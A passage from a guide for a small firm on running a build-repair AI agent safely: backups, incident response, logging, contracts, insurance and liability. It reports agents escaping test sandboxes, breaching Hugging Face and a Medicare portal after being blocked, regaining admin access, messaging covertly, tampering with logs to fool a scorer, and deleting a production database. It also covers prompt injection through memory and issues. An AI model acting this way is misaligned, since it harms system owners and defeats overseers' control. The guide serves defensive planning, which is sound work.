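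PocketOS was lucky that its supplier had another copy. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and backups restored only part of the data, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026).

### Preparing the build-repair agent

The firm can write down, for each kind of damage, how it would repair it and what it has to set up first.

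| What the agent does | Class | Repair | Set up beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes bad edits in the sandbox | Restored from a copy | Discard the session | A new session for each repair |
| Sends bad code to an "agent/" branch | Restored from a copy | Reverse that commit | Branch rules that forbid deleting branches or rewriting their history |
| Deploys a broken version to staging | Restored from a copy | Deploy the previous version | A deployment tool that keeps the last ten versions |
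| Wipes the staging database | Restored from a copy | Restore the latest snapshot | A snapshot before each deployment, in a separate account |
| Leaks the staging password | Compensable | Replace the password | Written steps that two people have tried |
| Deploys code that emails real customers | Irreversible | Send a correction | A staging system that can send only to test addresses |

The deployment tool should take the snapshots, because an agent that runs into problems may skip a step left to it. If a snapshot fails, the tool should refuse to deploy. The staging token must not work in the account that holds the snapshots.

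These preparations are nearly the same in all three deployments, since most of the damage happens on GitHub or the staging system. But in deployment C, the developer's own logins may let the agent delete production backups as well as production data. The firm can protect against this with storage that prevents anyone, including administrators, from deleting a backup for a fixed period, such as 30 days.

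The firm should practise restoring a database every three months. One person counts the records in the staging database and then deletes the database. A colleague who didn't set up the backups restores it from the written instructions, compares the record counts and notes how long the restore took. Afterwards, somebody tries to delete a test snapshot with each of the agent's tokens. If any attempt succeeds, the agent can destroy a backup, and the firm should move the snapshots before the agent's next run.

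## Detecting, stopping and reporting harm

A backup helps only if somebody notices the damage, and an agent that works at night can do a lot of damage before morning. Before the agent starts, the firm should decide who may stop it, who keeps the evidence and who must be told.

### The order of response

Suppose a developer gets an alert at 2:20 a.m. that the build-repair agent has tried to send a file to an address nobody approved. She should respond in this order:

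1. Stop new actions. She ends the session and turns off whatever starts new ones, or the next failed build will start the agent again.
2. Revoke the agent's credentials. She cancels the tokens at GitHub and the staging system, because a copied token still works after the agent stops.
3. Preserve the logs before anyone deletes the session or rebuilds the machine.
4. Find the affected systems. She checks everything the tokens could open and every address the agent contacted, not only the one in the alert.
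5. Notify the owners of those systems, including owners outside the firm.
6. Repair the damage, remove anything the agent left behind, and restart the agent only when somebody can explain what happened.

She can take the first two steps before she is certain. If the alert is false, the firm loses one overnight repair and a few minutes creating new tokens.

The first step can interfere with the third. A worker that tears down the sandbox at the end of a session, as in Red Hat's demonstration, removes the files and running programs an investigator would want. In deployment B, the developer can avoid this by blocking the machine at the firewall but leaving it on until somebody has copied its disk and listed its running programs. If she can't block it quickly and data is still leaving, she should shut it down and accept the loss of evidence.

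| Step | Deployment A | Deployment B | Deployment C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop new actions | Firm or Anthropic ends the session | The same, and the firm stops the worker | Developer closes the harness and disconnects the laptop |
| Revoke credentials | Firm | Firm, including the worker's key | Developer, or whoever administers the firm's accounts |
| Preserve logs | Firm exports the session log, Anthropic keeps the rest | Firm, for both the session log and its own server | A colleague copies the laptop's disk |
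| Find affected systems | Firm, with Anthropic's records of network traffic | Firm | Firm, once it knows there was an agent |
| Notify owners | Firm, and Anthropic if its own systems failed | Firm, and Anthropic if its own systems failed | Firm |
| Repair | Firm, and Anthropic for the harness and sandbox | Firm, and Anthropic for the harness | Developer, with the firm's help |

In C, the developer should change her passwords from another device, since an agent running under her account could read a new password she saves on the laptop. A colleague should copy the disk because the firm may later need to find out whether she or the agent made a particular change.

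Evidence of an attack can also be dangerous if agents can read it. After the February exercise in which a pasted prompt led Claude to send out cloud credentials, Anthropic staff shared the prompt in the company's chat system. Somebody pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat, so Anthropic added distinctive text to the conversation that would help it notice if an agent picked up the prompt. A small firm can keep a malicious issue in a file that none of its agents can open.

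### What keeps running after the agent stops

Ending a session stops the model from requesting anything new, but programs the agent has already started may continue. When the agent runs a command, the shell starts a program, and the kernel keeps that program running until it finishes or something kills it. A test server the agent started in the background can keep running without the model, and a task it scheduled for 4 a.m. can still start.

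In deployment A, the provider can remove the whole sandbox, which stops everything inside it. In B, ending the session at Anthropic doesn't necessarily kill a command on the firm's server, so the firm also has to stop the container or virtual machine. In C, closing the harness may leave programs running on the laptop, and restarting the laptop may not stop a program that starts automatically. In all three, anything already deployed to staging keeps running there.

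An agent with wide access can also create new ways into a system. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face and into part of OpenAI's own research network. In the first hours of 20 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, its responders removed six groups of containers that the models had created, 22 administrator accounts, and 311 software repositories that the agents had used to exchange messages. The day before, agents in a separate test had found key material left over from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access. That test used a different model, so stopping the first model would not have prevented this.

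OpenAI also had trouble finding every copy of the model. By 23 July its staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models, but on 29 July they found another version still available. The firm has the same problem on a much smaller scale. Before it declares the agent stopped, someone should check for user accounts, access keys, scheduled tasks and deployments created since the session began.

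The notes an agent keeps between sessions need the same check. Anthropic warns that a hidden instruction saved in an agent's memory, or in a project file it reads at startup, loads every time the agent starts. If the firm restores the code and cancels the access tokens but keeps the memory, the next session could begin with the same instruction and new tokens.

### What the logs must contain

A log should let an investigator reconstruct what the agent attempted, what the controls allowed and what they blocked, according to a column in SC Media by the chief executive of Pillar Security, which sells security for AI agents. Blocked attempts are worth recording even though they caused no harm, because a series of refusals is often the earliest sign of trouble and may come while the firm still has time to act.

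For the build-repair agent, each log entry should give the time, the session, the full tool call and its result, the credential the agent used, and the outcome of any automated check or human review of the call. The firm should also record the instructions and settings in force and which model answered, since a provider may substitute another model after blocking a request.

When an agent runs tests, even a complete session log shows only that it ran them and what the shell printed. It doesn't show which programs the tests started or what those programs sent over the network. An investigator needs records from the sandbox and the network to find that out, and different people hold them.

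| Record | Deployment A | Deployment B | Deployment C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, tool calls and results | Anthropic, and the firm if it exports them | Anthropic, and the firm if it exports them | Developer's laptop |
| Programs that ran in the sandbox | Anthropic, if it records them | Firm, if it records them | Developer's laptop, if anything records them |
| Network connections | Anthropic | Firm's firewall | Developer's laptop or the office firewall |
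| Code changes and deployments | GitHub and the staging system | GitHub and the staging system | GitHub and the staging system |

The records in the last row are the most dependable, because the agent's narrow tokens don't let it alter them. Help Net Security notes that security teams can view exported agent logs alongside everything else they monitor. That makes it easier to match a tool call at 2:15 with a deployment at 2:16, if all the systems record time the same way.

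Agents sometimes try to change the logs of what they did. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports their finding that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised message board, and that some of them tried to tamper with logs. The tampering was meant to trick the program that scored the test, not to hide anything from investigators. A firm that relied on those logs would still have been misled, so at least one copy needs to be stored where the agent can't write.

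Even an accurate log can also fail to reveal harm. Anthropic notes that if a hidden instruction leads an agent to send data through an approved service, the log records only a successful, authorised call. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect what tools return before the model reads it, although this adds delay and misses some attacks.

### When a virtual machine hides the agent

Many companies install security software on employees' computers that monitors running programs and raises an alarm when one behaves suspiciously. This software usually can't monitor what happens inside a virtual machine, which looks from outside like a single program, whatever an agent is doing in it. Anthropic's Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, and when Anthropic offered it to large companies, their security teams asked why their software showed them nothing of the agent's activity.

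Anthropic currently lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which it concedes is not the same as live monitoring. If an agent sends out a file at 2:15 a.m., the administrator's tools collect the log at 3:00, and somebody reads it at 9:00, the firm learns of the theft almost seven hours late. Collecting the log every minute would shorten the delay by 45 minutes at most. An alarm that wakes someone, or stops the agent automatically, would eliminate most of the remaining six hours.

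This loss of visibility is a drawback of the virtual machine recommended earlier for deployment C, but not a good reason to go without one. A virtual machine that doesn't contain customer documents prevents their theft from the laptop, whereas the security software might notice it. The firm can also recover some visibility by watching the virtual machine's network traffic from the host. In B, the firm runs the virtual machine itself, so it can also install monitoring software inside. In A, the firm has no access to the host and has to rely on the session log and the provider.

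### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In the July incident, OpenAI ran the model, the harness and the sandbox, as in deployment A. It was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The agents got past the network isolation around the tests through flaws in a shared service that supplied software packages. They entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to a timeline that Dubach, a commentator, takes from Hugging Face's report. It reported the intrusion to the police and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alarm about activity in OpenAI's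 own network led its staff to stolen credentials that matched those in Hugging Face's investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July, nine days after the agents got in, that its models were behind the breach, and told the public on 21 July.

OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to a test, but the on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop it. After an outage on 4 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the package service. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials, which were the right steps in a sensible order. They also closed the weaknesses they knew about. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the next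 day agents reached the internet by another route.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings, and OpenAI agrees that some of the signals could have triggered an earlier response. It says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know in early July how the agents were communicating, although another team had seen it in May. So the alarms worked, at least in part, but the information didn't reach the people who decided whether to restart.

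OpenAI has since put high-risk code in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, and it now uses models to monitor the agents' reasoning and actions. The company says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. But OpenAI applied the new monitoring to an incident it had already studied, so the claim is weak evidence that it would catch the next one. The new rule for responders is probably more valuable. They are expected to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a severe alarm is false. Under that rule, they would have had to justify continuing the test on 27 June.

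Agents can still do a lot in thirty minutes. Dubach counts 17,613 actions recorded from 9 to 13 July in Hugging Face's report, an average of roughly 150 an hour. At that rate, agents would take about 75 actions while the responders decided. OpenAI says it is working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the alarm.

### The Medicare portal

About three weeks before agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website, and nobody noticed. OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicines. When one agency's website blocked its access to some data, the agent turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved files that weren't public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

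Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and messages released on 23 November.

| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
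| 11 September | Agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | Prime minister's office and national cyber security officials know by now | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach only because it was reviewing billions of past test and training runs after the Hugging Face incident. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company then waited to understand more of the facts. He said it had learned to inform people even when it has only partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

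OpenAI caused most of the delay, but the agency added to it. The email went to an address for tips from the public. Staff checked that address once a day and opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. The news then took another eight days to reach the prime minister's office. A firm that must notify someone should therefore also telephone a named person and ask for confirmation. The first message can be short and say what the agent did, when, and through which account, what the owner should look for, and what the firm doesn't know yet.

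OpenAI gave notice faster in a later case. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports Kwon's statement that OpenAI told the state of New South Wales about another unauthorised access within 48 hours, because it now monitors tests as they run. OpenAI notified Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, but Hugging Face already knew about the attack. OpenAI was slow to give notice in the case that only it knew about, when the owner most needed to be told.

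Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced on 10 November that AI companies would have to report such incidents. But the recommendation his government accepted says only that it should "consider" mandatory reporting within a fixed time, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the recommendations set no start date. The government published them without the review's findings and plans to introduce a bill in 2027. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that they still decided for themselves whether to notify, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

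### Anthropic and outside evaluators

Anthropic's agents have also hacked other organisations' websites, according to Information Age's report on the October hearing. After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of conversation records. Its head of safeguards told the Australian hearing that the company had found no similar cases involving Australian websites.

Outside evaluators can also share responsibility for handling harm. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI later described incidents involving Irregular, a company that tests AI models, and the UK's AI Security Institute as separate from the Hugging Face attack. When an evaluator tests a provider's model, the two organisations need to agree who watches the network, who can end the test and who calls the owner of a system that the agent reaches by mistake. The firm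 should settle the same points if it hires a consultant to test its build-repair agent.

In October OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of old records, and it had informed over 100 organisations of incidents. The firm's agent produces far less data, so a colleague could search a year of its logs in an afternoon, but only if the firm has kept them.

### How far these cases apply to customers

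Neither the Hugging Face incident nor the Medicare one happened in an ordinary customer deployment. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was measuring what the models could do, so it had removed the safeguards that block dangerous requests. The agents' task in the tests was to attack systems, and the tests lacked the standing instructions and automatic reviewer that Codex customers get. The main model was a research version that was trained to be persistent and that OpenAI never intended to release.

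OpenAI has tested how much these differences matter. In preliminary experiments, using the harness and instructions from Codex reduced the models' tendency to break into systems outside the test, in some cases to 1% of its previous level or less. The automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked. Both results favour OpenAI's products, and nobody outside the company appears to have repeated them.

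The Medicare case is closer to everyday use because the agent was doing ordinary research and broke in after a website refused its request, though it also came from inside OpenAI and lacked the usual safeguards. The build-repair agent often meets similar obstacles, such as a missing file or a rejected login. PocketOS lost its database when a customer's agent, running a released model, met an obstacle of this kind.

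Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents won't escape their test environments. The sandboxes customers rent are separate systems with different controls, so they may not be equally weak. But the finding weakens one argument for deployment A, that a provider with a large security staff will surely notice when something goes wrong. OpenAI had such a staff and the relevant records, yet Hugging Face found the intrusion first, and Services Australia learned of its own from an email.

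Customers of a managed service would also depend on the provider for evidence. The Decoder reports METR's view that a thorough outside investigation needs complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models involved. METR's researchers got six days on OpenAI's premises after an attack that made international news. A firm of 40 people can't expect that kind of access, so it should regularly export its own session logs instead of relying on requesting them after an incident.

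### Preparing the firm to respond

The firm has nobody awake at 2:20 a.m. most nights, so it needs an automatic stop. A small program that the agent cannot access can watch the exported log and the firewall. If the agent contacts an unapproved address, tries to reach production or fails to log in several times, the program can end the session and cancel both tokens. Ordinary builds will sometimes trigger it. If that happens twice a month, the firm loses two overnight repairs and can adjust the rules.

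The program needs the power to cancel tokens but not to create them, so an intruder who took it over could do little more than interrupt the agent's work. In C, the program can't work reliably on the laptop, because an agent without a sandbox could switch it off. The firm can run it on another machine and have it watch GitHub and the staging system, but it would miss anything that stays on the laptop.

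Two people should rehearse the response every few months. One asks the agent to start a harmless background program that writes the time to a file every minute, then asks the other to stop the agent. If the file keeps growing, the stop procedure has missed the background program. They then try the revoked tokens at GitHub and staging, which should both refuse them, and use only the logs to work out when the program started and which session started it. Someone should also send a test message to the firm's security address on a Saturday to find out how long a warning from outside would go unread.

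## What contracts and insurance assign

The contract and the law determine who pays for any damage that remains even after a quick response and a successful restore. The table of controls shows that Anthropic patches the sandbox in deployment A, for example, but not whether Anthropic must compensate the firm when that sandbox fails. A company can accept the duty to secure a part while refusing nearly all of the duty to pay if it fails.

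Cloudways, which hosts OpenClaw for its customers, commits in its terms of 13 October 2026 to patching the agent software "on a managed cadence", without specifying a number of days. Under those terms, the customer is solely responsible for everything the agent does, even if it deletes a server through Cloudways' own tools, and for any runaway bill from the model provider. Cloudways also supplies templates for instructing an agent what not to do, but warns that these limits "are not technical controls". Akamai's *An AI agent sandbox for agents that write and run code*, an undated page for a product still in preview, advertises strong isolation and states that customers are responsible for their agents' "actions and outputs".

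### Warranties, indemnities, caps and exclusions

A warranty is a promise about a product, for example that it works as its manual describes. If the promise is false, the customer can claim for breach of contract. Many software companies supply their products "as is", which means they make no promises about quality beyond those written in the contract.

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's loss from a particular kind of claim, usually one brought by an outsider. If a provider has indemnified the firm against copyright claims, and someone sues the firm because the agent copied their code, the provider defends the firm and pays any judgment. That indemnity does not cover a lawsuit from a client whose database the agent wiped.

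A liability cap is the most that one party can owe the other, often the past year's fees. An exclusion of indirect loss takes that loss out of the claim before the cap applies. If an agent wipes a database, the cost of rebuilding it is usually a direct loss, while profit lost because a client leaves as a result is usually indirect. If rebuilding costs $20,000, the lost profit is $50,000 and the cap is $30,000, a provider at fault would owe only the $20,000 for rebuilding. The line between direct and indirect loss is often disputed.

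### What the business terms say

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* carry no version date. AWS (2026) last changed its customer agreement on 1 June. OpenAI divides its terms between a general services agreement and its *Service terms* (2026). The *Service terms*, updated on 13 November, include a clause on agents and override the services agreement where the two conflict. The current services agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to such documents. In the table, "2025" marks details from the May 2025 version of that agreement, and a customer should check those details against the current text.

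| | Anthropic | OpenAI | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the agent's actions | Customer, for all activity under its account | Customer | Customer, unless AWS's own breach caused the activity |
| Warranty of the service | None, "as is" | Works materially as documented (2025) | None, "as is" |
| Provider's indemnity | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
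| Customer's indemnity | Claims over its data, or over use that breaks certain rules | Claims over its applications and content, or over use that breaks the agreement (2025) | Claims over any use of the service |
| Cap | 12 months' fees | 12 months' payments | 12 months' payments for the service at fault |

None of the three companies makes an exception for actions that the model chose by itself. OpenAI's clause is the most explicit, making the customer responsible for what "dots and related agentic features" do, including any purchases. ConductAtlas dates this change to 30 September 2026. The customer must also give clear instructions, set limits and review the agent's actions, to a degree that suits the task and its possible consequences. A firm that let an agent work every night and never read its log would be in a weak position to blame OpenAI for the result. It isn't clear whether the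 clause covers a harness that the customer wrote and connected to OpenAI's API, but this may not matter much, because the 2025 agreement already made customers responsible for all activity under their accounts.

AWS also requires customers to configure its services properly and back up their own content. If an agent on AWS erased a database with no backup, AWS could cite that clause, whatever caused the erasure.

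Each provider indemnifies the customer against one kind of claim, while the customer indemnifies the provider against several. None of these terms apply the cap to indemnities, so the customer could owe a provider far more than the provider could owe the customer. AWS also charges customers by the hour for staff time spent answering legal demands connected with the claims they indemnify.

The intellectual property indemnity also has exclusions that matter for an agent that repairs code. Anthropic doesn't cover a claim to the extent that it arises from combining the model's output with technology from elsewhere, or from the customer's changes to that output. A build repair is always combined with somebody else's code. If a copied function infringes by itself, the indemnity probably still helps, but the provider could argue that an exclusion applies.

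### Lost data

If the worst thing an agent can do is delete data, the contract's wording on lost data matters more than the size of the liability cap. AWS excludes the "value of your content" in a separate item, so the exclusion seems to cover both direct and indirect losses. A customer might therefore recover nothing for the data itself, even when AWS was at fault.

Anthropic's terms exclude indirect losses, "including" lost profits, revenue and data. A customer could argue that this exclusion covers lost data only when the loss is indirect, so the cost of rebuilding a database would be recoverable up to the liability cap. Anthropic could reply that the list treats all lost data as indirect. An arbitrator would decide, because the terms send disputes to arbitration in San Francisco or, for European customers, Dublin.

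Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI's exclusion of indirect loss did not apply if OpenAI broke its own security commitments, although the cap still did. Neither applied in cases of gross negligence. ConductAtlas quotes the exclusion from the current agreement, but its quotation stops before any exceptions, and its summary of the cap is machine-written. A firm that plans to rely on either exception would need to read the current agreement itself.

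The cap can also be smaller than the firm expects. Suppose the firm pays AWS $30,000 a year, including $3,000 for the service that runs the agent. If that service is at fault, the AWS cap is $3,000.

### Beta services

Claude Managed Agents, the service in deployments A and B, was still in beta according to the documentation described earlier. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic's liability for a beta service is capped at $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less, and it owes no indemnity, even for copyright claims. These terms override the ordinary ones, so a firm that pays $30,000 a year could recover at most $1,000, which is at least $29,000 less than if the service were not in beta.

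OpenAI also excludes its beta services from every indemnity. AWS's service terms dated 11 May cap its liability for a preview at what the customer paid for that preview over 12 months, so a customer that paid nothing could recover nothing. AWS also advises customers not to put sensitive data into a preview unless AWS has told them otherwise. The 40-person firm should find out in writing which of its agent services are in beta, and ask again whenever it switches on a new feature.

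These are all standard terms. A large customer may be able to negotiate a higher cap, perhaps a separate one for lost data, but a firm that spends $30,000 a year has little bargaining power.

### When the developer uses a personal account

In deployment C, the developer may have signed up as an individual. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in effect since 1 January, cover individuals and incorporate the same service terms, so the clause on agents applies to her too. OpenAI caps its liability to individuals at the greater of 12 months' payments and $100, according to ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability*. If she pays $20 a month, the cap is $240.

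The cap is low, and the contract is between her and OpenAI, so the firm has no rights under it even though the firm's data is at stake. If the firm moves her to a company account, it at least becomes a party to the contract, can see the bill and can close the account when she leaves.

### OpenClaw's licence

OpenClaw's maintainers publish it under the MIT License, a common open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the software. The maintainers provide it "as is" and accept no liability for any claim or damages.

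The arrangement has some advantages for the user, who pays nothing, can inspect and repair the code, and, unlike an AWS customer, doesn't have to indemnify anybody. But the user has no contract with a company that has the money to cover losses. A user who pays a host such as Cloudways gets a contract, but Cloudways says it doesn't control the software, and its customers remain responsible for what the agent does. A user who connects OpenClaw to a commercial model also has to accept the model provider's terms.

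### Why a disclaimer rarely stops an outsider

A disclaimer is part of an agreement, and an agreement ordinarily binds only the people who made it. Suppose the build-repair agent destroys data belonging to one of the firm's clients. The client never accepted Anthropic's terms or the MIT License, so it hasn't agreed to a liability cap or given up any claim. The disclaimer usually won't prevent the client from successfully suing a provider or a maintainer, though other legal obstacles may.

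The client's only contract is with the firm, so the client will probably claim under it first. The firm can't defend itself by saying that its supplier disclaimed all liability, unless its own contract with the client contains a similar term.

If the client sues the provider instead, the firm may still end up paying. If a client sued AWS over what the firm's agent did, the claim would concern the firm's use of the service, so AWS could ask the firm to cover its costs and any judgment. Anthropic could try the same with a claim over data the firm supplied, except to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own breach or violation of law. The provider's disclaimer does not affect the client's claim, but the indemnity shifts the cost to the firm. Because the indemnity has no upper limit, it may be the most dangerous clause in the contract for a company of 40 people.

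### What insurers exclude and cover

In the United States, a firm's general liability policy, which pays when the firm injures someone or damages property, probably wouldn't cover a loss like this, though firms often assume it would. The standard policy covers damage to tangible property, which it defines to exclude electronic data, and this limit has little to do with AI.

Insurers have since added exclusions aimed at AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American market, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and injuries such as libel if they arise out of generative AI. A narrower one removes cover only for libel and similar injuries. Each insurer decides whether to add them, so two firms with the same basic policy can have different cover. An agent built on a language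 model would almost certainly count as generative AI. If its repair made a client's machine overheat, the broad exclusion could remove the firm's cover.

For the build-repair agent, professional liability and cyber insurance matter more. Professional liability insurance, which technology companies often buy under the name "errors and omissions", pays when a client loses money through the firm's mistakes. Cyber insurance pays for things like restoring the firm's own data and responding to a break-in. These policies may not mention agents. A cyber policy may require an attack or a system failure, and an insurer could argue that a deletion by an agent with a valid login was neither. Some insurers have written broader exclusions than Verisk's. In 2025 W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, drafted one for professional and management policies that applies to any actual or alleged use of AI.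 An errors-and-omissions policy with that wording would be of little use here.

A small market has formed to fill the gap. In 2025 Armilla, which works with insurers at Lloyd's of London, introduced a policy for losses from AI systems that perform worse than expected. Armilla first assesses the system, and the policy pays out if performance later falls well below that assessment. This suits gradual decline, such as a model getting worse at sorting invoices, better than a sudden failure, such as an agent deleting a database after a year of working well. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, ties its cover to a standard for agents called AIUC-1, which calls for outside testing, restrictions on the agent's tool calls, and logs of its activity.

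These requirements resemble the measures the firm needs anyway, but an insurer may treat a wrong answer about them as a reason not to pay. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked an American court to cancel a cyber policy because the customer, an electronics manufacturer, had misstated where it used multi-factor authentication, and the customer agreed to the cancellation. A manager at the 40-person firm could innocently make the same kind of mistake by stating that every agent runs in a sandbox when a developer runs one on her laptop without a sandbox.

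### Who pays for $400,000 of lost client data

Suppose the build-repair agent destroys data that belongs to one of the firm's clients. The answer to who pays depends on several assumptions:

- The agent could reach the data in all three deployments, and nobody can restore it.
- The client proves a loss of $400,000 and claims only against the firm, under a contract without a cap.
- In A and B, the firm pays the provider $30,000 a year, on ordinary rather than beta terms.
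- In C, the developer pays for a personal account, or uses OpenClaw.
- If the provider's own part failed, the firm can prove fault, no exclusion applies, and the provider pays the full cap.
- The firm has no insurance for the loss.

| Cause of the loss | Deployment A | Deployment B | Deployment C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent misuses access that the firm or developer gave it | Firm $400,000 | Firm $400,000 | Firm $400,000 |
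| Sandbox fails | Firm $370,000, provider $30,000 | Firm $400,000 | Firm $400,000 |
| Harness fails | Firm $370,000, provider $30,000 | Firm $370,000, provider $30,000 | Firm $400,000 |

The first row describes the most likely case. At both Replit and PocketOS, the agent deleted data with access it already had, without breaking out of anything. In that case, using the managed service doesn't make it easier for the firm to recover money.

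Even in the table's best case for the firm, the provider pays only 7.5% of the loss, and the assumptions also favour the firm. Under Anthropic's beta terms, the provider's share falls from $30,000 to at most $1,000, or to zero if an arbitrator decides that lost data, or the money the firm owes its client, counts as indirect loss.

If the yearly chance of a destructive action is 2%, as guessed earlier, the right to recover $30,000 is worth at most $600 a year (0.02 × $30,000), and that assumes the provider is at fault every time. By comparison, removing the agent's production access reduced the expected loss by $7,900 a year. Compensation from the provider is therefore a poor reason to choose a managed service, though the firm may have other, good reasons to do so.

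The firm's contract with the client makes a bigger difference. If that contract had capped the firm's liability at $50,000, the firm would owe at most that amount, and the client would bear the other $350,000. A client that hands over valuable data may therefore insist on a higher cap or on proof of insurance.

Insurance can shift the largest part of the loss. If the firm has an errors-and-omissions policy with a $500,000 limit and pays the first $10,000 of any claim, the insurer would pay $390,000 of a covered $400,000 loss, 13 times the most that the provider would pay. If the policy excludes AI, the firm bears the whole loss. In C, the insurer might also dispute the claim because the firm never mentioned the developer's agent when it applied for the policy.

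Before the agent starts work, the firm should ask its insurance broker whether the policy would pay if the agent deleted a client's database without anyone telling it to. It should ask for a written answer that cites the supporting clause, and ask again at each renewal, since an insurer can add an exclusion then.

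## What the law assigns

If the build-repair agent destroys a client's data and the client sues the provider or OpenClaw's maintainers, a court will decide the case under general law rather than a contract. General law also fills the gaps in the client's contract with the firm. Most of this law is older than AI agents, and courts have rarely applied it to them.

### What a court has to find out

The model issued the command that deleted the data, but the client can't sue it, because a model is not a legal person and owns nothing. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American law that judges often follow, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. In law, an "agent" is a person or company that acts for somebody else, so an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. A court will therefore look for the people who decided to run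 the program, gave it access or built the part that failed.

The court also needs to know who controlled that part, and the firm's table of who can change, patch and monitor each control would be useful evidence. What the client has to prove depends on the type of claim. In a negligence claim, the client must show that somebody failed to take reasonable care. Under strict product liability, the client must show that a product was defective, but not that anybody was careless. In both cases, the carelessness or defect must have caused the loss.

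Some legal rules depend on what a person intended, which makes them hard to apply to a program. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ayres and Balkin propose that courts instead use objective standards and ask whether the people who designed and deployed the system acted reasonably. Negligence law already works this way, so it needs little change to cover the build-repair agent.

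### Negligence in the three deployments

American judges sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the barge's owner was careless if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

cost of precaution < probability of harm × size of loss

By the earlier estimates, removing the agent's production login reduces the expected loss by $7,900 a year. If the change takes a developer two hours and costs perhaps $200, a firm that left the login in place would find it hard to argue that it took reasonable care. A court would seldom do this calculation, but the client's lawyer could make the same point by asking why an agent that repairs builds could open the production database at all.

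The cause of the loss determines whose care the court would examine.

| Cause of the loss | Deployment A | Deployment B | Deployment C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent misuses access it was given | Firm | Firm | Developer, and the firm as her employer |
| Sandbox fails | Provider, and the firm if it ignored a warning | Firm | Developer and firm, and whoever wrote the sandbox |
| Harness fails | Provider | Provider | Vendor or maintainers, and the developer if she skipped an update |
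| Outsider hides an instruction in an issue | Outsider, firm and perhaps provider | Outsider, firm and perhaps provider | Outsider, developer, firm and perhaps provider |

The outsider in the last row is the most to blame, but the client may never find out who it was. The firm could argue that the outsider's crime, rather than its own carelessness, caused the loss. Courts usually reject this defence if the crime was exactly what a careful person would have guarded against. Every major provider warns its customers about prompt injection, so a firm whose agent reads a public issue tracker can hardly call such an attack unforeseeable.

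In deployment C, the firm may be liable even though it never knew about the agent. An employer generally has to pay for harm that an employee carelessly causes while doing her job, however careful the employer was, and repairing builds is the developer's job. A rule against unapproved agents might not protect the firm, because courts often treat a forbidden way of doing permitted work as part of the work. Under German law, an employer can escape liability in claims outside a contract by proving that it chose and supervised the employee carefully. A firm that had never asked its developers which agents they run would struggle to prove that.

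A client who sues the provider in negligence may also fail because American and English courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial loss to somebody who had no relationship with the defendant. If the agent makes a machine overheat and burn, the owner has lost property and can claim. Whether erased data counts as property is disputed, and lost profit usually doesn't. The client's relationship is with the firm, which is another reason to expect the client to sue the firm instead.

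### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

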